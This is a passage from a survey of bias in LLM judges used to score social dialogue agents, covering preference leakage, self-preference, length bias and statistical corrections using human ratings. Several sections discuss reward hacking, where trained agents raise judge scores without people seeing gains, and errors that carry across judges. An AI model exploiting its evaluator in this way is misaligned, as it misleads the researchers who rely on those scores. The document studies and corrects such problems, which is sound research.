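The partner's scores suggest that the trained models may have learned to concede. When GPT-3.5 talked with the best trained model, people gave GPT-3.5 5.55 for reaching its goals and the trained model only 4.29. When it talked with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 got 3.64 and GPT-4 got 5.25. Training on GPT-4's scores would teach a model to concede if GPT-4 gives a character credit for a friendly agreement whose terms favour the other side. Wang and colleagues instead take the partner's higher scores as a sign that the agreements satisfied both sides. A researcher could test whether the models concede by comparing the agreed prices in bargaining tasks with each character's target.

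### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained to copy text that the judge did not select. Preference leakage is the inflated score that a judge gives to a model trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model. One example is GPT-4 favouring a GPT-distilled model such as COSMO.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training, to avoid contamination from other models' text. The three large models then judged the trained models in pairs, comparing their answers to two sets of questions for an assistant.

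For two students, A and B, the preference leakage score measures how far each one's win rate rises when its own teacher is the judge:

score = ½ × [(A's win rate from its own teacher − A's average) / A's average + the same for B]

Here the average is a student's mean win rate across the two teachers as judges. If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, both averages are 50% and the score is (10/50 + 10/50) / 2 = 20%.

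| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that judges strongly favour their own student models in most pairs. But their score measures how much two judges disagree, so it can't show which one is biased. GPT-4o and Llama hardly disagreed about each other's students, so most of the effect could come from Gemini judging differently from the other two. The score also can't detect a bias that GPT-4o and Llama share.

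The leakage weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, it fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. COSMO, a student of GPT-3.5 judged by GPT-4, is closest to the last case. Leakage of that size would be far too small to detect in the SODA paper's comparisons. In SOTOPIA-π, the judge and the teacher were the same model.

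A similar pattern has appeared in models that read images as well as text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour its successors, which reused much of its training process.

The training method mattered too. Copying the teacher's answers gave the score of 23.6%, while training on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers gave 5.2%. This resembles SOTOPIA-π, where cloning inflated GPT-4's goal scores about three times as much as self-reinforcement did, and it is the best support for the family-preference explanation.

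The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers. GPT-4o correctly identified its student's answer in a pair 52% of the time, which is about chance. A small trained classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart with 82% accuracy, so the answers carried traces of their origin. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. A judge can therefore favour a student for its style without identifying it. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, which suggests that social dialogue is more exposed to it.

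Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's, using pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT text, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured how often GPT-4 chose that answer when people preferred the other, and subtracted the rate of the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 percentage points in favour of the models trained on GPT text. This figure has the same flaw as Wataoka and colleagues' metric, but if Vicuna and Alpaca lost most of these pairs, the flaw would have made the bias look smaller.

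### Later social agents trained on judges' scores

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi et al., 2025) used a judge's scores more directly. GPT-4o held conversations with itself and afterwards rated how much each remark had contributed to the character's goal, the relationship and the exchange of knowledge. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, then used reinforcement learning to raise the ratings the reward model gave it. GPT-4o was also the main judge in the final test.

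Yu and colleagues checked for reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. They had five judges and four human annotators score the trained models on the hard tasks. The table compares training on the goal rating alone with training on all three.

| Scored by | Goal rating only | All three ratings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.21 | 7.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 0.90 |
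| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.49 | 7.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.56 |
| People | 5.80 | 5.89 | 0.09 |

All five judges found a clear gain, so a preference peculiar to OpenAI's models can't explain it. Yu and colleagues take this agreement as evidence against reward hacking, but people found almost no gain. Judges from different companies may overrate the same things, in which case their agreement is weak evidence. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that when a model learns to exploit one judge's errors, the errors carry over to judges from other model families.

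The human figure is too uncertain to settle the matter, because it comes from 28 conversations per model. SOTOPIA-π used the same number, and its standard error for a difference between two models was about 0.7 points, so the real gain could easily have been 0.6. People ranked the three models they compared in the same order as GPT-4o did. The correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's was highest, at 0.87, for the model trained on all three ratings, but that model also had the largest gap between GPT-4o's average score and people's, at 1.92 points.

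Length may have contributed to the judges' scores. The imitation model used 37 words per remark and 14 turns per conversation, while the final model used 77 words and 20 turns, nearly three times as much text. Yu and colleagues present this as a sign of richer conversation, but training with a judge that rewards length could also produce the increase.

The reward left out some qualities, including keeping secrets. Across all 90 tasks, the average score GPT-4o gave for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 for the imitation model to −0.61 for the model trained with the reward. The true decline may be larger if GPT-4o overlooks leaks as GPT-4 did.

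More recent projects use the same method with different judges. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a single Qwen model play every character and used GPT-5's SOTOPIA scores as the reward. They list reward hacking among the practical problems and filter out low-quality turns to limit it. Their model improved even more on qualities outside the reward, such as seeking compromise, but a GPT-5 model scored those too, so the improvement could still reflect GPT-5's biases. *SocialRL* (2026) also measures success with a judge's ratings of goals and relationships. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* takes its reward from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reports human preferences alongside the judge's scores.

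Such checks are still necessary. In *SocialArena* (2026), a randomly chosen annotator matched the experts' verdict on social behaviour 84% of the time, and every model judge did substantially worse.

Kang and colleagues based most of their reward on outcomes instead. The program's check of the agreed plan made up 80% of the reward, and a judge's check of the conversation made up the rest. Training raised Qwen3-8B's verified success from 20.4% to 28.3%. Its goal rating, which was not part of the reward, also rose from 7.47 to 7.83. A rival training method reached a goal rating of 7.86 but only 24.6% verified success. A developer choosing by the judge's goal ratings would have picked the rival, which completed nine fewer of the 240 tasks.

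## Ways to correct the scores

To correct both leniency and source preference, researchers need people to rate a sample of texts from each source. Changing the prompt or the judge is cheaper, but each change corrects a narrower error, and some introduce new ones.

### Both orders and equal length

When researchers show the judge each pair in both orders to balance out position bias, they need a rule for pairs where the two verdicts differ. Chen and colleagues call a pair a tie if each order produces a different winner, but if one order produces a tie and the other a winner, they keep the winner. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, drop inconsistent pairs instead.

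Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of replies, each with one GPT reply and one human-written reply, in both orders. The GPT reply wins in both orders in 45 pairs, loses in both in 30, and the winner changes with the order in 25. The GPT win rate is 57.5% if researchers count those 25 pairs as ties, worth half a win each, and 60% if they drop them. Neither figure shows whether the GPT replies deserved to win, because swapping the order doesn't remove the judge's preference for one source. Swapping also doesn't apply to SOTOPIA, where the judge scores one episode at a time.

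Researchers can control for length by including it in a regression and estimating what the scores would be at equal length. Spiliopoulou and colleagues did this and still found self-preference. The method can overcorrect, because a longer reply is sometimes better. If doubling a reply's length raises the judge's score by 0.6 points and the human score by 0.2, only the difference of 0.4 is bias. GPT-4's turns on the hard SOTOPIA tasks were 2.7 times as long as people's, or 1.43 doublings, so at those rates a fair correction would take 0.57 points off its scores. Removing the whole effect of length would take off 0.86 and penalise GPT-4 for detail that people valued.

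Length is only one of many possible biases. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, doubt that researchers can list them all and correct them one by one.

### Rubrics and scales

More detailed instructions don't always help. Zhou and colleagues described each part of SOTOPIA's scales to GPT-4. For relationships, for example, a score from −5 to −3 meant that the relationship was deteriorating, with more conflict or detachment. With these descriptions, GPT-4's correlation with the human scores fell for believability, social rules, secrets (from 0.22 to 0.03) and finances (from 0.62 to 0.57). The researchers published only correlations for this test, so we can't tell whether the descriptions made GPT-4 less lenient.

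A fine scale can also suggest more precision than the judge has. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a test by Thonet and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 scored answers to questions about meetings on a scale of 1 to 10. When compared with human scores, GPT-4's scores fell into only three distinct groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. If the same is true of dialogue, the difference between a 7 and a 9 may mean little. A three-point scale would avoid this false precision, but a lenient judge would still give too many top scores.

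The judge can also compare two answers on one quality at a time. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried this with four judges that strongly favoured their own answers to requests to an assistant. Each judge chose a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the overall winner.

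Judging one quality at a time reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four judges. The researchers measured self-preference on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored almost equally. They counted how often a judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer when both came from other models. Most of the reduction came from one judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three must have been only 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. The paper describes the original method as pairwise comparison in one place and single scoring in another, so the change of format may explain part of the effect.

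Asking these judges to reason before giving a verdict sometimes slightly increased their self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues also got inconsistent results from reasoning.

### Rewording to hide the author

If a judge favours text that it recognises as its own, disguising the text should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng tested this with multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, using pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. A separate model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Thirty annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change and saw no difference in quality.

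When the judge's own answer was wrong, the synonyms made it somewhat more likely to choose the correct rival answer. The rate rose from 28.3% to 31.4% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small. When cases where the judge's own answer was correct were also counted, accuracy improved for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

Harmful self-preference increased when the researchers disguised authorship more thoroughly, by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They suggest that when the judge can't tell the answers apart by style, it picks the one it agrees with.

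Rewording suits factual answers better than social dialogue, where the wording is part of what the judge should rate. If a model rewrote a person's short, abrupt reply, the new version might be more or less natural than the original. Researchers would need people to rate the reworded replies too, and could then use the human ratings directly.

### Another judge, or several

If the judge comes from a company whose models wrote none of the text in the test, it can't favour its own text or that of related models. It may still favour machine-written text in general. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, models unrelated to GPT-4 favoured GPT-4's product descriptions.

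The replacement may also be a worse judge. In a pilot for SOTOPIA, the correlation between Llama 2's goal scores and the human scores was 0.24, against 0.71 for GPT-4. For relationships it was 0.11 against 0.56. Current models are much stronger, but researchers still need to check them on the task. Yang and colleagues gave 20 models pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and four did about as well as guessing. Two of these were the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, so the required one-letter reply may have been the problem.

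Self-preference in the same study ranged from −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat. These differences matter less when choosing an outside judge, because self-preference has no effect on a test that contains none of the judge's own text.

Mahbub and Feng recommend a panel of judges that decides by majority vote, but they don't report testing one. A panel helps when its members make different mistakes. If each of five judges picks the better reply 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority picks it 84% of the time.

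Taking a majority vote among several judges can make a shared preference worse. Suppose five judges favour GPT text so much that each picks a better human-written reply only 40% of the time. If their remaining errors are independent, the majority picks it just 32% of the time. Averaging scores doesn't help either. If each judge adds half a point to GPT text, the average is also half a point too high. *Sotopia-RL* may be a real example, since scores from five judges from different companies all showed a clear gain from training, but people saw almost none.

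### Retraining the judge or altering its activations

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that judges trained for the task can outperform larger general models and better resist common biases. They also question how long such judges remain reliable as the models they assess change.

A judge fine-tuned on GPT-4's judgments could learn its source preference along with its standards. *JudgeLM* (2023) fine-tuned a judge on 100,000 such judgments, at a cost of about $4,000. Human labels would avoid that problem, but they are scarce. SOTOPIA has human ratings for only 222 episodes.

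In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove self-preference by altering the judge's activations, the internal numbers it calculates as it processes text. They had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and used three unrelated models to decide which summary was better. In one version, they averaged the activations behind biased and unbiased verdicts separately, then added the difference between the averages while the model judged. In another, they used optimisation to find numbers that made the unbiased verdict more likely when added to the activations.

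They also fine-tuned a copy of the judge on examples of right and wrong verdicts. The table shows how many of the original verdicts each method reversed when the authors were hidden. A perfect method would reverse 100% in the first column and 0% in the others.

| Method | Wrongly picked its own summary | Rightly picked its own summary | Rightly picked GPT-3.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
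| Activations, averaged difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Activations, optimised | 97% | 47% | 50% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the averaged difference mostly pushed the judge towards GPT-3.5's summary, whether or not that summary was better. Suppose that 80 of 100 original verdicts were right, half of them for each model. The optimised change would lower that number to about 61 and the averaged one to about 55, while fine-tuning would raise it to 82.

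A prompt that warned the judge about self-preference corrected none of its wrong choices. The paper also reports that this prompt reversed every justified choice of the judge's own summary, which is hard to believe and may be a misprint. Outside researchers can't use the activation methods on GPT-4 because OpenAI has not released its weights.

### Correcting the average with human ratings

Researchers can also leave the judge as it is and measure its error. They have people rate a random sample of the texts and use the difference to adjust the judge's average:

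corrected mean = judge's mean over all texts + mean of (human score − judge's score) in the sample

Dorner and colleagues study this method, called prediction-powered inference. On average, its estimate equals the mean score people would have given all the texts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for yes-or-no verdicts and samples of any size.

Suppose GPT-4 scores 1,000 conversations and gives them an average of 7.8. People rate a random 100 of them, and their scores are 0.9 points lower than GPT-4's on average. The corrected mean is 7.8 − 0.9 = 6.9. If GPT-4's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the differences have one of 1.5, the standard error is about

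√(2²/1,000 + 1.5²/100) = √(0.004 + 0.0225) = 0.16

The 95% range is therefore about 6.6 to 7.2. The formula treats the two sets of conversations as separate, which makes little difference here. If the human scores also have a standard deviation of 2, the mean of the 100 human ratings alone would have a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.20. Adding GPT-4's scores makes the estimate about as precise as one from 150 human ratings. Having GPT-4 score thousands more conversations would add little precision, since most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.

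When the judge agrees poorly with people, this correction can be less precise than the human ratings alone. Dorner and colleagues describe a version that takes a weighted average of the corrected mean and the mean of the human ratings. With the best weight, this average is never less precise than the human ratings alone.

### A separate correction for each author

Applying the same correction to every text removes the judge's average leniency but not its preference for one source over another. Suppose people wrote half of the 1,000 conversations and a GPT model wrote the other half, and the human-rated sample has 50 of each.

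| | Human-written | GPT-written | GPT text's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's mean score | 7.5 | 8.1 | +0.6 |
| Human score minus GPT-4's, in the sample | −0.5 | −1.3 | |
| Mean after one correction of −0.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 | +0.6 |
| Mean after separate corrections | 7.0 | 6.8 | −0.2 |

The single correction lowers both means by the same amount, so the GPT text still scores higher. Separate corrections put the human writing ahead. They work whether GPT-4 favoured its own style, gave longer text higher scores or scored everything within a narrow range, because researchers need to know only the size of the error for GPT text and for human text.

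Splitting the sample makes each estimate less certain. With the same standard deviations as before, each corrected mean has a standard error of √(2²/500 + 1.5²/50) = 0.23, and the difference between them has a standard error of 0.33. The human writing's lead of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. To reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.1, researchers would need about 450 human ratings for each author, even with unlimited scores from GPT-4.

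"Author" should mean each system in the test, not just "human" or "model", because a judge's error can differ between two models even when its overall agreement is high. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the correct yes-or-no verdicts 85% of the time, its estimate of a system's score can be up to 15 percentage points too high or too low. Without further information, the judge's ranking of two systems is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

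They also show how a judge can reverse the ranking of models that are better than it is. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and 5 more right, and model B gets the same 80 and 10 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A disagrees with the key on 5 questions and B on 10. A therefore scores 95% and B 90%, even though B answered more questions correctly.

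### Correcting win rates

For yes-or-no verdicts, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the judge's two error rates. Their formula also works for pairwise comparisons without ties. If p is the GPT text's win rate according to the judge,

corrected win rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is how often the judge picks the GPT reply when people prefer it, and q₀ is how often it picks the human-written reply when people prefer that. Suppose q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7, and people prefer each kind of reply half the time. The judge gives the GPT text a win rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. The formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%.

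This correction still works if the share of GPT wins in the human-rated sample differs from the share in the full test. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased in that situation. The correction does require q₀ and q₁ to be the same in both sets, so rates measured on COSMO's replies may not apply to another model's.

The formula also magnifies errors in the judge's win rate when the judge is inaccurate. For GPT-4 judging its own replies in Wataoka and colleagues' data, the two rates were 0.945 and 0.425. This makes the denominator 0.37, so a 1-point error becomes a 2.7-point error in the corrected win rate.

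In an example from Lee and colleagues, with rates of 0.9 and 0.7, about 200 human labels produce a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. The judge's rate in that example is 30%, which corrects to exactly 0, so part of the interval falls below zero and doesn't count toward its width. By the same formula, an interval that narrow would take about 640 labels if the true rate were 50%.

### How many human ratings a judge can save

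The saving from prediction-powered inference depends on the correlation r between the judge's scores and the human scores. Even with unlimited judge scores, n human ratings can be worth at most

n / (1 − r²)

The next table applies this to 100 human ratings, using GPT-4's correlations for model-played characters in SOTOPIA.

| Dimension | Correlation | Most that 100 human ratings can be worth |
|---|---|---|
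| Goal completion | 0.71 | 202 |
| Finances | 0.62 | 162 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 125 |
| Secrets | 0.22 | 105 |

So GPT-4 could at best halve the number of human ratings needed for goals, and it would barely reduce the number needed for secrets. For yes-or-no scores, Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better when researchers choose the sample at random and use only the scores.

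They also prove that a judge can at most double the value of the human ratings if its verdicts are right no more often than the model under test succeeds at its task. That condition is likely to hold when an older judge assesses a newer, stronger model. GPT-4 did not double the value of the ratings for any of the six models in Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench data. Larger gains are possible when judging is much easier than the task itself. In dialogue, this probably applies to checking whether a buyer met a target price but not to rating naturalness.

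A small human sample can still help with rankings. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested the correction with correct answers for only 5% of the questions in three exam-style benchmarks. The Spearman correlation between the resulting model rankings and the true ones was 0.77 on science questions and 0.79 on olympiad maths, though the uncertainty ranges were wide (0.45 to 0.89 for science).

### Limits of the human ratings

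All these corrections assume the human score is correct, although people often disagree. In SOTOPIA, kappa between annotators was only 0.2 for believability, and alpha was 0.07 for the news summaries on which the SODA paper based its warning. Random disagreement makes a correction less precise. Shared preferences are a bigger problem, because a correction based on annotators who like long replies will also favour long replies. Dorner and colleagues point out that crowdworkers can be biased too, in which case their ratings need correcting against experts' ratings.

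For a fixed budget, it is usually better to rate more conversations than to add annotators to each one. Suppose the difference between the judge's score and the average of two annotators has a variance of 2.25, half of which comes from the annotators. With 400 ratings, researchers could have two people rate each of 200 conversations, for a standard error of √(2.25/200) = 0.11. If four people rated each of 100 conversations, the variance would fall to about 1.69, but the standard error would rise to √(1.69/100) = 0.13. Researchers still need two or more annotators on some conversations to measure how well annotators agree.

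Several recent papers propose standards for reporting judge scores. *JudgeMoE* (2026) asks for the score range and the way researchers extracted the score. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) asks for the direction and size of the judge's error, the spread of its scores and the reliability of the human ratings. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) has a checklist that begins with whether the judge assessed model-generated text or other text. A study that compares GPT dialogue with human dialogue does both. Adapted to dialogue, a paper should report:

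- the exact version of the judge, the date, the full prompt, the scale, and whether the score is the number the judge wrote or an average over its probabilities
- who or what wrote each text, including any model whose output a system was trained on, and the average length for each author
- for pairwise comparisons, how often the verdict changed with the order and how the researchers counted those pairs
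- the judge's average score minus the human average, separately for each author, with a confidence interval
- the standard deviation of the judge's scores beside that of the human scores, which reveals a compressed scale
- how many texts people rated, how the researchers chose them, and how well the annotators agreed
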